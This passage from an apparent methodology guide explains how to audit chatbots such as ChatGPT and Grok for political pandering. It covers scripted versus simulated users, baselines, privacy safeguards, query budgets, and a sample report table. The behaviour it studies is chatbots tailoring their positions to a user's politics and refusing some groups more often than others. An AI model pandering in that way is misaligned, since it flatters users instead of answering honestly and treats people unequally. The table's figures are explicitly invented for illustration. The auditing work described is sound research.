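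Scripted users may also be unrealistic. *AI Pandering* (2026) used language models to play users with different politics in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok. Such users can respond to the chatbot, but their conversations may then differ in more than politics. Fixed scripts are better for showing that the cue caused a difference, while simulated users and real accounts are better for testing whether that difference persists in more natural conversations.

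Auditors lack a neutral baseline, but they don't need to know what a neutral user would get to show that a chatbot answers conservatives and liberals differently, because the baseline cancels out when the two groups are compared. A claim that the chatbot accommodates one side more does depend on the baseline, so auditors should make it only if it holds for every baseline tested.

Audits of real accounts raise serious privacy concerns, since Dash and colleagues found personal data in more than a quarter of stored memories. The Algorithms+Elections Project let participants read every answer and hide any part before sharing it, then ran software to remove sensitive information. These protections can leave gaps in the data. If conservatives hide more political passages than liberals do, the remaining answers may not be comparable, so the auditor should report how much each group hid.

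Timoneda describes the API bill for testing one system as modest. The main constraint on testing the product is time. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours, and at that rate, 2,180 conversations of ten messages each would take about 18 days. A group with a small budget should cut topics or cues before scripts or baselines, because a narrow result is more useful than a broad one that nobody can interpret.

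### A one-page report

Timoneda suggests that developers publish four results for each topic: the share of users who get an answer, how that share changes with their politics, how the position changes, and what refusals convey. The invented report below adds the average so readers can compare it with the differences it might hide. Depending on the topic, group A is conservatives, climate sceptics or people who dislike pineapple on pizza, and group B is their opposites. The average is weighted as if 40% of conversations contained no cue and 30% came from each group.

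| | Abortion | Climate change | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position, weighted by use | 5.6 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Share answered, no information about the user | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Share answered, group A / group B | 40% / 20% | 60% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Average position, no information about the user | 6.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Average position, group A / group B | 4.0 / 8.0 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 3.0 / 9.0 |
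| Gap in position (Lee's bounds) | 4.0 (2.5 to 5.5) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | 6.0 (6.0 to 6.0) |
| Lean of refusals, group A / group B | 4.6 / 5.8 | 7.5 / – | – |
| Change in the gap since the last release | +1.5 | 0.0 | +0.2 |

The rows other than the averages show that the chatbot accommodates both sides on abortion, answers conservatives twice as often as liberals, and refuses 40% of climate sceptics' questions. A reader who saw only the averages might conclude that it is balanced on abortion and accurate on climate change.

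In a real report, each estimate should have a confidence interval. Miller also recommends listing the numbers of questions and clusters, which here are scripts and conversations. A note below the table should give the product version, test dates, memory settings, judge error rates and the source of the usage weights.
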